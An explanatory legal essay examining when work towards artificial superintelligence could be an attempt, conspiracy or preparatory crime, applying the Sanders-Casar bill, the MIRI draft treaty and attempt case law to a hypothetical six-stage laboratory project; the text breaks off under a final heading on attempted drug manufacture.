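# Attempt, conspiracy and preparation liability for developing superintelligence

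## The question and the legal terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This definition comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt ASI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (the Sanders-Casar bill) in the US Congress. The bill would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying ASI.

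Criminal law is one way to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, but for most serious crimes, such as homicide, no one is guilty until the harm has occurred. Supporters of a ban doubt that punishment after the harm would be worth much. Scher and colleagues, for example, regard a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals do not match human interests) as an irreversible threat.

On the day before a superintelligence exists, a laboratory might have a data centre full of chips, signed contracts, a strong but lawful model and a training run that will finish overnight. If the crime of "developing superintelligence" is complete only when a superintelligence exists, nobody at the laboratory has committed it yet. A prosecutor would need either an inchoate offence, which is a crime that a person commits before, or without, the harm the law aims to prevent, or a statute that makes one of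 the earlier acts a crime in itself.

### How a laboratory builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of these weights, rather than engineers writing the model's behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues stress that the result is largely opaque even to its makers. Investigators in a criminal case may therefore find no blueprint of a superintelligence to seize, and staff learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

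Researchers first try a new network design, training method or mix of data on small models, where a failed experiment costs little. In scaling experiments, they train progressively larger models, plot how the error falls, and extrapolate the curve to estimate how a much larger run would perform. In that larger run, called pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights to predict the next one. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a grader scores the results, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use finished models to build new ones, for instance to write training code, run experiments and grade other models' answers. Scher and colleagues worry most about this last practice, arguing that if AI systems take over AI research,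 the feedback loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, that the chips carry out over a whole run. For an ordinary dense network there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Two of the six operations are for making a prediction and about four are for calculating the correction. A model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴, a little above the estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. One can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run and the operations each sustains per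 second. Reinforcement learning complicates both methods because it uses a lot of compute to produce trial answers as well as to learn from them, and anyone drafting a compute threshold has to decide whether to count the compute used for trial answers.

MIRI's *Summary* of the model treaty gives three compute thresholds: monitoring above 10²² FLOP, a ban on post-training above 10²³ and a ban on any training above 10²⁴. These are cautious guesses. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve.

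### The example project

The legal questions are easier to follow on one set of facts. Suppose a laboratory goes through six stages.

| Stage | What the laboratory does | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes scaling and algorithm research on small models | About 10²⁰ FLOP a run |
| 2 | Raises funding and signs chip contracts | None |
| 3 | Carries out a large precursor run | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
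| 4 | Trains the resulting model further, so that it can do AI research | About 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 | Lets the model design and train its successor | Unknown in advance |
| 6 | Has a successor that meets the legal definition of superintelligence | None further |

A precursor run is a training run whose product is not itself prohibited but is a step towards a prohibited system. The project is invented, but its figures are realistic. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster finishes a stage 1 run in under five hours. Stage 3 would take the same cluster almost 500 years, but 100,000 of these chips could complete it in about a month. According to an estimate MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than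 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses ten times that threshold, and is probably modest for the largest developers in 2026.

Stage 1 looks like ordinary computer science, and stage 3 looks like heavy industry. The day before the superintelligence exists falls at the end of stage 5, when the model, rather than people, may be doing most of the work.

### What a crime consists of

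US lawyers usually divide a crime into conduct, circumstances, result and fault. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, gives the example of killing a federal official: pulling the trigger is the conduct, the victim's office is a circumstance and the death is the result. Some crimes require no result, but a thought alone is never a crime, so a laboratory's ambition to build a superintelligence is not punishable without an act or agreement.

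The word "develop" fits this scheme badly because it has two meanings. It can mean bringing something into existence, in which case the finished system is a result and the offence is incomplete until stage 6. It can also mean working on something, as when a company "develops" a drug that never reaches the market. On this reading, the laboratory may be committing the full offence in stage 5 or much earlier, and the prosecutor does not need to charge attempt. A legislature can settle this by defining the word. If it doesn't, defence lawyers will argue for the first, narrower reading on the ground that people should be able to tell when they are breaking the law.

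Fault is the state of mind that an offence requires. The usual American terms come from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute adopted in 1962 and reissued with explanatory notes in 1985. Many states follow it in part, and federal courts cite it. Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints the sections that define these terms. A person acts with purpose when it is his "conscious object" to cause a result, and with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts with recklessness when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Negligence ranks below the other three and applies when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

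At stage 5, a director who wants the successor to be superintelligent acts with purpose. An engineer who doesn't care either way but is practically certain that it will be superintelligent acts with knowledge. There may be few such engineers, because no one can predict capabilities from compute well. A colleague who puts the chance at one in ten and starts the run anyway acts recklessly, provided a court finds that risk substantial and unjustifiable.

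Purpose may be easier to prove here than in most criminal cases because, as Scher and colleagues point out, many AI laboratories state that their goal is to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. But a mission statement is better evidence of a company's long-term aim than of what a particular team wanted from a particular run in stage 3.

A laboratory might answer that it would build a superintelligence only if it could do so safely. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. The laboratory's condition is therefore irrelevant if the legislature means to prevent any superintelligence from existing, but the laboratory has an argument if the legislature means to prevent only loss of control. A drafter who wants to close off that argument should specify which harm the offence is meant to prevent.

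If an offence does not specify the required state of mind, the code requires at least recklessness by default. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law has no such standard scheme, and judges work out the required state of mind from each statute's wording, context and case law.

### The offences that come before the harm

A person attempts a crime when they intend to commit it and their conduct goes beyond mere preparation. Preparation is conduct that comes too early to count as an attempt, even if the person has a criminal aim. Under the Model Penal Code, the conduct must be a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose, while in England the act must be "more than merely preparatory".

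The fault required for an attempt can be higher than for the completed crime. The English Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences* gives the example of criminal damage, which a person can commit recklessly but can attempt only by intending the damage. Recklessness about surrounding circumstances may still be enough, so a person who intends to damage property by fire can be guilty of attempted aggravated arson while merely reckless about endangering life. Under a ban on superintelligence, a case could depend on whether "the system is superintelligent" is a result of training or a circumstance. If it is a result, prosecutors must show that the defendants meant to achieve it. If it is a circumstance, the one-in-ten colleague might be guilty of an attempt. A result seems the more natural reading, since the system gains the property only through training, but a careful drafter would settle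 the question in the statute.

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The offence is complete upon agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* (2020), although some American statutes also require an overt act, meaning a step by one of the parties to carry out the plan. English law requires no such step. Two founders who agree in stage 2 to build a prohibited system could therefore be guilty before they acquire any chips.

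Solicitation is asking, hiring or encouraging another person to commit a crime. Most US states now have a general solicitation statute, according to vLex's *§ 28.01 General Principles*, a treatise chapter. The draft code in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 18* requires the speaker to consciously desire the crime; knowing that the words will probably help is not enough. In 2008, England replaced its equivalent, incitement, with three offences of encouraging or assisting crime, two of which require only a belief that a crime will follow. A supplier who believed that a customer would build a superintelligence, but had no wish to see one built, is therefore at greater risk of liability in England than under the D.C. draft.

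Complicity is liability for helping or encouraging a crime that another person commits. Under the federal provision in the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like*, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence is punishable as if he had committed it. Complicity requires an offence, so on the day before stage 6 a supplier could be an accomplice to an attempt, if the laboratory's conduct already amounts to one, but not to the completed crime. A related rule covers a person who acts through an innocent agent, someone without criminal responsibility. In Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, it applies to a defendant who "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, which describes a deceived employee better than an AI model.

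A preparatory offence is a specified early act that a statute makes a complete crime in itself. Possessing counterfeiting equipment is a federal example. A legislature could treat a precursor run the same way, and prosecutors would then not need to show how close stage 3 had come to stage 6.

### Attempt in federal and English law

The United States has no general federal attempt statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025) explains that state attempt laws apply to crimes generally, while Congress has criminalised attempt offence by offence, for example for murder and drug trafficking. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Attempt*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, makes the same point. In 1971 a national commission proposed a code with a general attempt provision, but the effort to enact the code effectively ended in the Senate in 1982.

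A federal ban on developing superintelligence would therefore cover attempts only if Congress wrote attempts into it. Even if Congress left them out, some early work could still be prosecuted under the general federal conspiracy statute. Oddly, two people who agreed on the project in stage 2 could then face prosecution, while one person who carried it alone to the end of stage 5 could not, unless "develop" already covered that work.

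In England, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* makes it a crime to attempt almost any offence that is triable on indictment, which broadly means the more serious ones. If Parliament made developing superintelligence an indictable offence, attempting it would automatically be a crime too. The Act does not cover attempts to conspire or to aid and abet, so an investor who tried and failed to fund the example project would not be guilty of attempted complicity, though he might still be guilty of encouraging or assisting an offence.

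### What kind of authority there is

No court has ruled on whether work towards a superintelligence is an attempt, a conspiracy or any other inchoate crime. Lawyers have to argue from other material, which varies greatly in quality.

Court decisions on attempt and conspiracy are the most reliable guide to what those words mean, because a legislature that uses them in a new ban would normally adopt their settled meaning. The decisions are less helpful for applying the words to a laboratory, because even the defendants may not know what the finished crime would have looked like in the case of a training run. In a robbery case this is clear, so a judge can ask how close the defendant came to it.

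Statutes on preparation and on weapons show how early a legislature can intervene, but not that judges would go as far without a statute. A law about plutonium or nerve agents can define a physical substance, whereas a law about superintelligence would have to define a level of ability. Free-speech rulings apply to stage 1 more directly than anything else, because published research is speech whatever its subject. In the United States, courts can rely on those rulings to invalidate even a clearly written federal statute.

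Treaties bind states, and an individual can usually be prosecuted only after a state has passed its own law. Bills and model treaties bind no one. They show what their drafters thought necessary, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called it unclear how much support the Sanders-Casar bill would receive. Licences, injunctions and civil fines show what regulators do in practice. Regulators usually act on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, so their success in stopping a project is poor evidence that a jury would have convicted anyone for it. Moral philosophy has no legal force, but it can help a legislator decide whether stage 1 should be a crime, a question that case law does little to answer.

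## What the bills and draft treaties say about early development

Bills and draft treaties that would ban superintelligence mostly don't leave early development to the law of attempt. They directly prohibit things a laboratory does well before stage 6, such as running a very large training job or owning a certain kind of model. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban "precursor" systems and pause large-scale training, as well as banning superintelligence itself. The sponsors' summaries and the press paraphrase the bill differently in places, and the differences matter because a court would go by the bill's exact words.

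### How the Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced "forthcoming" legislation in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The definition had changed by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September.

In their 3 September summary, Sanders and Casar counted a system as superintelligent if it matches or outperforms people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it "can easily be modified" to do so. Their 23 September release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports much the same test from the bill text, which covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

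Under the earlier wording, a model that equals people at a broad range of tasks would count, and a prosecutor could have argued that such models already existed. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The later wording requires a system to beat people in most domains.

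The phrase about easy modification matters even more for early liability, because it means a laboratory could break the ban on superintelligence at the end of stage 4 if a little more training would turn its model into one. Without the phrase, the ban would apply from stage 6, or from whatever point a court decides that "developing" a superintelligence starts.

A second branch in both versions covers a system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system that was good enough at hacking and planning could meet this test without being better than people at most things. The 3 September summary also mentioned "undermining" the government, a much looser word that is not in the later release.

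### Precursor systems

The most important clause for early development covers systems that are not superintelligent. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in Reason by a critic of the bill, describes the clause in the most detail. The bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and calls each a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company.

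The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan adds that the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. According to Common Dreams, Casar also told reporters that the bill prohibits the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

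In stage 4 of the example project, the laboratory deliberately gives its model the first of these traits. That would be a complete offence even if the successor never appeared, so prosecutors would not have to argue about how close stage 4 is to stage 6. In stage 5, the laboratory would also deploy the model internally.

It is harder to tell whether the bill covers stage 2. As Reason describes the clause, it prohibits funding a system that displays a listed trait, and no such system exists in stage 2. An investor who paid everything up front might escape liability, while one who paid in instalments would be funding a prohibited system once the model showed the trait. The sponsors' summaries mention no limit on domestic chip contracts. Sanders had dealt with new data centres separately in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill of March 2026.

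The ban on possession creates a separate problem because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Suppose the laboratory finishes stage 3 without intending to automate research, then tests the model and finds that the model can automate it. The laboratory now possesses a prohibited system, and its own test report is the best evidence against it. If a drafter wanted laboratories to test their models and report the results, the law would need to protect those that report promptly.

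Reason mainly objects that the clause would outlaw models already in use. In their own release, the sponsors claim that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. Reason concedes that a doubling may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

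That reading is fair, but the trait concerns "the process" of AI research and development, which could also mean the whole process rather than a few steps in it. If automating any step were enough, a simple script that tries different training settings would qualify, and Congress can hardly mean that. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also reads the bill more narrowly and expects that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Still, a laboratory whose models do most of its engineering would take a serious risk by relying on the narrow reading.

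Casar has said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Reason found that the bill uses the phrase only once and does not define it. The first precursor trait seems to cover the practice, but it is broader. A model that helps human researchers work three times as fast is greatly accelerating AI research, even if it does not help build its own successor.

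### The pause on large-scale training

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. On a literal reading, the pause could last indefinitely if the department never filled all its positions. After the pause, the department would have to grant a company a charter before it could develop or sell such systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment.

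Stage 3 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold. A run of that size would breach the pause whatever the laboratory's reasons, even if its only product were a model for designing medicines. The runs in stage 1 would have to be 100,000 times larger to be affected.

A laboratory probably couldn't avoid the pause by dividing stage 3 into eleven runs of just under 10²⁵ FLOP, each continuing from the weights that the last one produced. In Stan's account, the threshold applies to the system's total compute, not to each run. The sponsors also want to punish people who "circumvent" the pause, and splitting a run for no technical reason is an obvious example.

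### Attempts and reckless violations

Accounts of the criminal penalties differ on what conduct they cover. Both of the sponsors' summaries describe penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. Tom's Guide reports prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who "recklessly violate" the law. The sponsors compare that maximum to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason describes penalties for both reckless and intentional violations. Companies could forfeit assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

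An attempt usually requires purpose, not just recklessness. In ordinary speech, to attempt something is to try to do it, and nobody tries to bring about a result that they merely regard as possible. Purpose also matters in principle because the conduct in an attempt may do no harm and may look exactly like lawful work. A stage 5 training run looks the same from outside whether the staff hope for a superintelligence or a better coding assistant, and only their aim makes the first an attempt. If recklessness were enough, a driver who sped home and hurt nobody might be guilty of attempted manslaughter.

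Suppose a law banned only superintelligence itself and punished reckless violations. On the night before the stage 5 run finishes, the director who wants a superintelligence could be guilty of an attempt, if the law covered attempts, but the colleague who puts the chance at one in ten could not. If the successor turns out to be superintelligent, both may have committed the full offence by morning. If it doesn't, which the colleague thinks far more likely, he has committed no crime. A recklessness standard would make it easier to convict him afterwards, but he still couldn't be prosecuted beforehand.

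Under the precursor clause, prosecutors could charge a completed offence by the end of stage 4, because the prohibited system exists by then. They would have to prove only that the defendant was reckless about whether the model had a listed trait, assuming the bill uses "reckless" in its usual sense. That should not be hard at a laboratory that trained the model to do AI research. Even in stage 3, a manager whose previous model had sped up the company's research could hardly claim that the risk had never occurred to her.

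Recklessness still requires awareness of the risk, which may reward people for not looking for it. Staff who avoid testing for a trait are harder to convict than staff who test for it, find it and carry on. Compulsory testing would reduce the problem, and the sponsors want the new department to monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle.

The sponsors' summaries may use the word "attempts" loosely. Read literally, their line covers people who try to break the law but not people who succeed. MeriTalk paraphrased it as covering those who "violate or attempt to circumvent" the bans, which makes more sense. If the bill punishes both attempts and reckless violations, a court would probably still require purpose for attempts and require only recklessness for completed violations.

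If the bill has no attempt clause, federal law has no general one that would apply instead. A laboratory that the authorities stopped after 9 × 10²⁴ operations could then argue that it had not yet trained an advanced system. The government would answer that the pause covers the work of development as well as its product. This dispute again comes from the ambiguity in "develop", at a different stage.

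### Compute caps and research bans in the draft treaties

The MIRI draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the bill's figure. It would also limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, and stage 4 would use 100 times the compute allowed. Training DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the MIRI training limit but not triggered the bill's pause. The agreement would also have governments move any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities, so officials should learn of the laboratory's plans in stage 2.

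The small runs in stage 1 fall far below even the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. To cover them, Scher and colleagues want governments to outlaw research of any scale that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without such a rule, work like that in stage 1 would produce better algorithms, which would gradually make the compute limits less effective. Suppose researchers cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today.

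The research ban would be much harder to enforce in a criminal court than the compute limits. An expert witness can estimate how many operations a training run used, but whether a paper on a faster training method "advances towards" superintelligence is a matter of opinion, and its author may have been trying to make chatbots cheaper. Both provisions of the agreement prohibit the early step itself, so prosecutors applying the national laws that implement them would not need the law of attempt.

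In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold that governments would agree on, and negotiations to create an agency to enforce it. The proposal is now mainly of historical interest. ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti leads, later drafted the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, but it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law.

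The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It is a public appeal, not a legal text. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They do not specify which acts should be illegal, so a signatory could consistently support anything from a ban that applies only at stage 6 to the whole MIRI agreement. Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently, the statement allows for the prohibition to end.

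Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, S. 321, would prohibit Americans from carrying out AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations, from investing in Chinese AI development, and from trading AI technology with China. The bill is not about superintelligence, but it shows how early a ban can apply. The offence depends on who the partner is, regardless of how powerful the model is. The example laboratory would be in breach at stage 1 if it wrote its papers with a partner covered by the bill, but it could reach stage 6 without a breach if it had no link to China.

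| Stage | Sanders-Casar bill | MIRI draft agreement | 2023 compute-cap treaty | October 2025 statement | S. 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research on small models | Outside the pause | Ban if the work advances towards superintelligence | Below any likely cap | Unspecified | Ban if in China or with a covered partner |
| 2. Funding and chips | Ban on funding once a system shows a precursor trait | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | No cap on funding or chips | Unspecified | Ban on investing in Chinese AI and on AI trade with China |
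| 3. Precursor run, 10²⁶ FLOP | Pause from 10²⁵, then a charter | Ban above 10²⁴ | Ban if above the agreed cap | Unspecified | As stage 1 |
| 4. Training to do AI research | Ban on precursor systems | Ban on post-training above 10²³ | Ban if above the agreed cap | Unspecified | As stage 1 |
| 5. Model trains its successor | Ban on using the precursor system | Ban above the compute limits and on the research | Ban if above the agreed cap | Ban, if "development" includes unfinished work | As stage 1 |
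| 6. Superintelligence exists | Permanent ban | Ban | Ban if above the agreed cap | Ban until the conditions are met | As stage 1 |

### The bills after the November 2026 elections

According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then, including S. 321, lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the new Congress with new numbers and any changes they want.

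Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if their side won. Its prospects are better than in the outgoing Republican Congress, but still poor. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and he could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has nonetheless asked for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban.

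Casar may accept a narrower bill. According to Reason, in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. Such a bill could omit stage 3 and concentrate on stages 4 and 5. It would also have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill leaves undefined.

The drafts are good evidence of where people who want a ban think it has to begin. The Sanders-Casar bill and the MIRI agreement would both stop the example project by stage 3, long before anyone has a superintelligence. The drafts are much weaker evidence of how a court would apply the same words. American judges sometimes resolve a serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and "could lead to" superintelligence can be read in several ways. A prosecutor might argue that the six listed traits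 are only examples, and that a more efficient training method from stage 1 also "could lead to" superintelligence. A judge worried about punishing ordinary computer science would probably treat the list as complete.

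## Court decisions on when preparation becomes an attempt

Suppose a country makes it a crime to create a superintelligence, or to attempt to, but has no rule against precursor runs. Police raid the example laboratory partway through the project and find emails proving that its directors want a superintelligence. Whether the directors are guilty of an attempt then depends on how far the project has got. Courts have used several tests for such questions, and under some the directors would be guilty a stage or two earlier than under others.

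### The last act

In the 1850s John Eagleton, an English baker, agreed to supply a parish's poor with loaves of three and a half pounds each, but delivered lighter ones. The parish credited his account but, according to Casebriefs, a study site for law students, discovered the fraud before paying him. In *Regina v Eagleton* (1855) the judges upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain the money by false pretences. Baron Parke explained that acts "remotely leading towards" an offence are not attempts, but that Eagleton had done "the last act, depending on himself". If he had needed to do anything more to get the money, the judges would have decided the other way.

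This test gives offenders every chance to change their minds, but police who step in early may have nothing to charge. The example laboratory could finish stages 3 and 4 without committing an attempt. In stage 5, it might meet the test perhaps weeks before a superintelligence exists, because if the model designs and trains its successor without help, the last human act is starting that process.

Later English judges did not always require the last act. In *Rex v White* (1910), a man had put poison in his mother's glass, possibly as one of several planned doses. The court rejected his argument that giving a dose too small to kill could not be attempted murder, but added that merely buying the poison would not have been enough. A prosecutor might compare a series of training runs, each continuing from the last, to a series of doses, though the comparison is weak because laboratories, unlike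 someone poisoning a drink, have many innocent reasons to continue.

### Dangerous proximity

Lincoln Peaslee, a Massachusetts carriage painter, had insured his goods for much more than they were worth. He set out turpentine and wood shavings in his workshop, left a candle on a shelf about six feet away, and offered an employee $25, then $50, to light it. The employee refused. The two later drove to within a quarter of a mile of the building, where Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned back.

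In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote that preparation can amount to an attempt if it comes "very near to the accomplishment of the act". He called this a question of degree and said the nearness required can vary with how much alarm the crime causes. The court still overturned the verdict because the indictment did not mention Peaslee's offer to pay an employee to set the fire.

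Prosecutors of an AI laboratory would rely on the remark about alarm. They would argue that if a superintelligence could kill everyone, a court should find an attempt at an earlier stage than it would for arson. But Holmes also required a defendant who plans to do everything himself to intend to commit the crime "without much delay", at a time and place where he is able to. At stage 3 the laboratory can't produce a superintelligence that soon, even if its directors want to.

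Massachusetts removed this limit by statute, and only for arson. Under the statute, as *Commonwealth v. Coutu* explains, a person who arranges combustible material with intent "eventually" to start a fire commits an attempt. In *Commonwealth v. Mehales* (1933), the court applied it to a man who had not finished his preparations.

In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals required more for an attempt than Holmes's remark about alarm might suggest. Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for an employee they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They tried the bank and several building sites but never found him. The court had no doubt that Rizzo meant to commit robbery, but it reversed his conviction because the men had not found anyone to rob. It compared them to burglars still looking for the building they plan to break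 into.

Defence lawyers could make a similar argument about stage 3. The laboratory wants to build a superintelligence but is still looking for a design or training method that will produce one.

### Unequivocal conduct

Some judges have asked whether the defendant's conduct would, by itself, convince an observer of the criminal purpose. In *Davey v Lee* (1968), an English court approved a test of this kind, which requires an act that is immediately connected with the specific crime and "cannot reasonably be regarded as having any other purpose".

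In an older English case that Holmes cited, a man lit a match, intending to burn a haystack, but stopped when he noticed that someone was watching. Holmes treated this as an attempt. Under a strict version of the unequivocal-conduct test, however, the man might go free if he had a pipe in his mouth, even if he later confessed.

The directors' emails would not help the prosecution on that version either, and a training run is at least as ambiguous as a lit match.

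### The substantial step

The Model Penal Code's drafters considered these tests and several others, and chose one that generally makes attempts easier to prove. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set out their reasoning in *United States v. Jackson* (1977). Under the code, courts look at what the defendant has already done, whereas proximity tests focus mainly on what he still has to do. A court can therefore find a substantial step even if major steps remain. The step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose, but it doesn't have to prove that purpose on its own.

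In Jackson's case, a group planned to rob a Brooklyn bank on 14 June 1976. They arrived too late to enter with the manager, recruited another man, checked for cameras, covered the car's number plate with a false one, and postponed the robbery for a week. One member, arrested on another charge, then told the FBI about the plan. On 21 June the three remaining men circled the bank and parked nearby for half an hour, then noticed FBI agents and drove off. Their car contained two loaded sawn-off shotguns, masks and handcuffs. The trial judge thought it a close question whether they had attempted a robbery. The Second Circuit upheld convictions for attempts on both days.

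The Fifth Circuit required even less in *United States v. Mandujano* (1974). Roy Mandujano took $650 from an undercover officer in a San Antonio bar and left to buy an ounce of heroin from a contact. He came back an hour later, said he couldn't find the man, and returned the money. The court held that taking the money was a substantial step and upheld his conviction for attempted distribution, although he never had any heroin and the government had not proved that the contact existed.

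The code also lists seven kinds of conduct that can count as a substantial step. If one of them strongly corroborates the defendant's purpose, a judge may not rule it insufficient as a matter of law. The jury still decides whether the defendant is guilty.

| The code's example | Closest counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|
| Lying in wait for, searching for or following the intended victim | None, since the crime has no particular victim |
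| Enticing the victim to the place of the crime | None |
| Reconnoitring the place of the crime | Inspecting a data centre for the final run |
| Unlawfully entering the building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen | Breaking into another company's data centre to use its chips |
| Possessing materials specially designed for the crime, or which can serve no lawful purpose of the defendant's | Holding training code that is useful only for building a superintelligence |
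| Possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the place of the crime, with no lawful purpose | Installing such code in the data centre |
| Soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the crime | Persuading a deceived engineer to start the final run |

Rizzo was searching for his victim, which is on the code's list, so his appeal would have been much weaker under the code. The most useful entry against a laboratory is the one on possessing materials. It covers materials specially designed for the crime, which ordinary AI chips are not, but it also covers materials that serve no lawful purpose for whoever has them. A company with millions of chatbot customers has an obvious lawful purpose for 100,000 chips, while one that sells nothing and has announced that it will build only a superintelligence may not.

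The code also has a last-act rule. Where a crime requires a result, a person attempts it by doing something he believes will cause that result "without further conduct on his part", even if he does not want the result. In stage 5, an engineer who is certain that the successor will be superintelligent, but doesn't care, could therefore be guilty as soon as he has done everything he needs to do. A colleague who puts the chance at one in ten lacks the necessary belief.

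### "More than merely preparatory" in England

England's 1981 Act left judges to decide whether the last-act test had survived. In *Regina v Gullefer* (1990), a man had bet on a greyhound that was losing, so he climbed onto a fence beside the track to disrupt the race. He hoped that the stewards would declare it void and that the bookmaker would have to return his stake. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet gone to ask for the money. It declined to adopt the last-act test from *Eagleton* and held that an attempt begins when the defendant "embarks on the crime proper".

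In *R v Jones*, also from 1990, Jones's partner was leaving him for another man. According to a student handout from Exam Papers Practice, Jones bought a shotgun, shortened the barrel, put on a crash helmet with the visor down, got into his rival's car and pointed the gun at him. The rival grabbed the gun and threw it out of the car. Jones argued that he hadn't done the last act, because the safety catch was still on. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder, but treated buying, shortening and loading the gun and putting on the disguise as preparation.

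The handout also describes defendants who were guilty of attempted burglary because they were trying to get into a building and would have committed burglary once inside. The start of "the crime proper" is harder to identify when the crime is creating a superintelligence. The most natural answer is the training run in stage 5 that is meant to produce it. Stage 4 gives the laboratory a tool for that run, so it looks more like Jones shortening his gun.

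### Attempted drug manufacture

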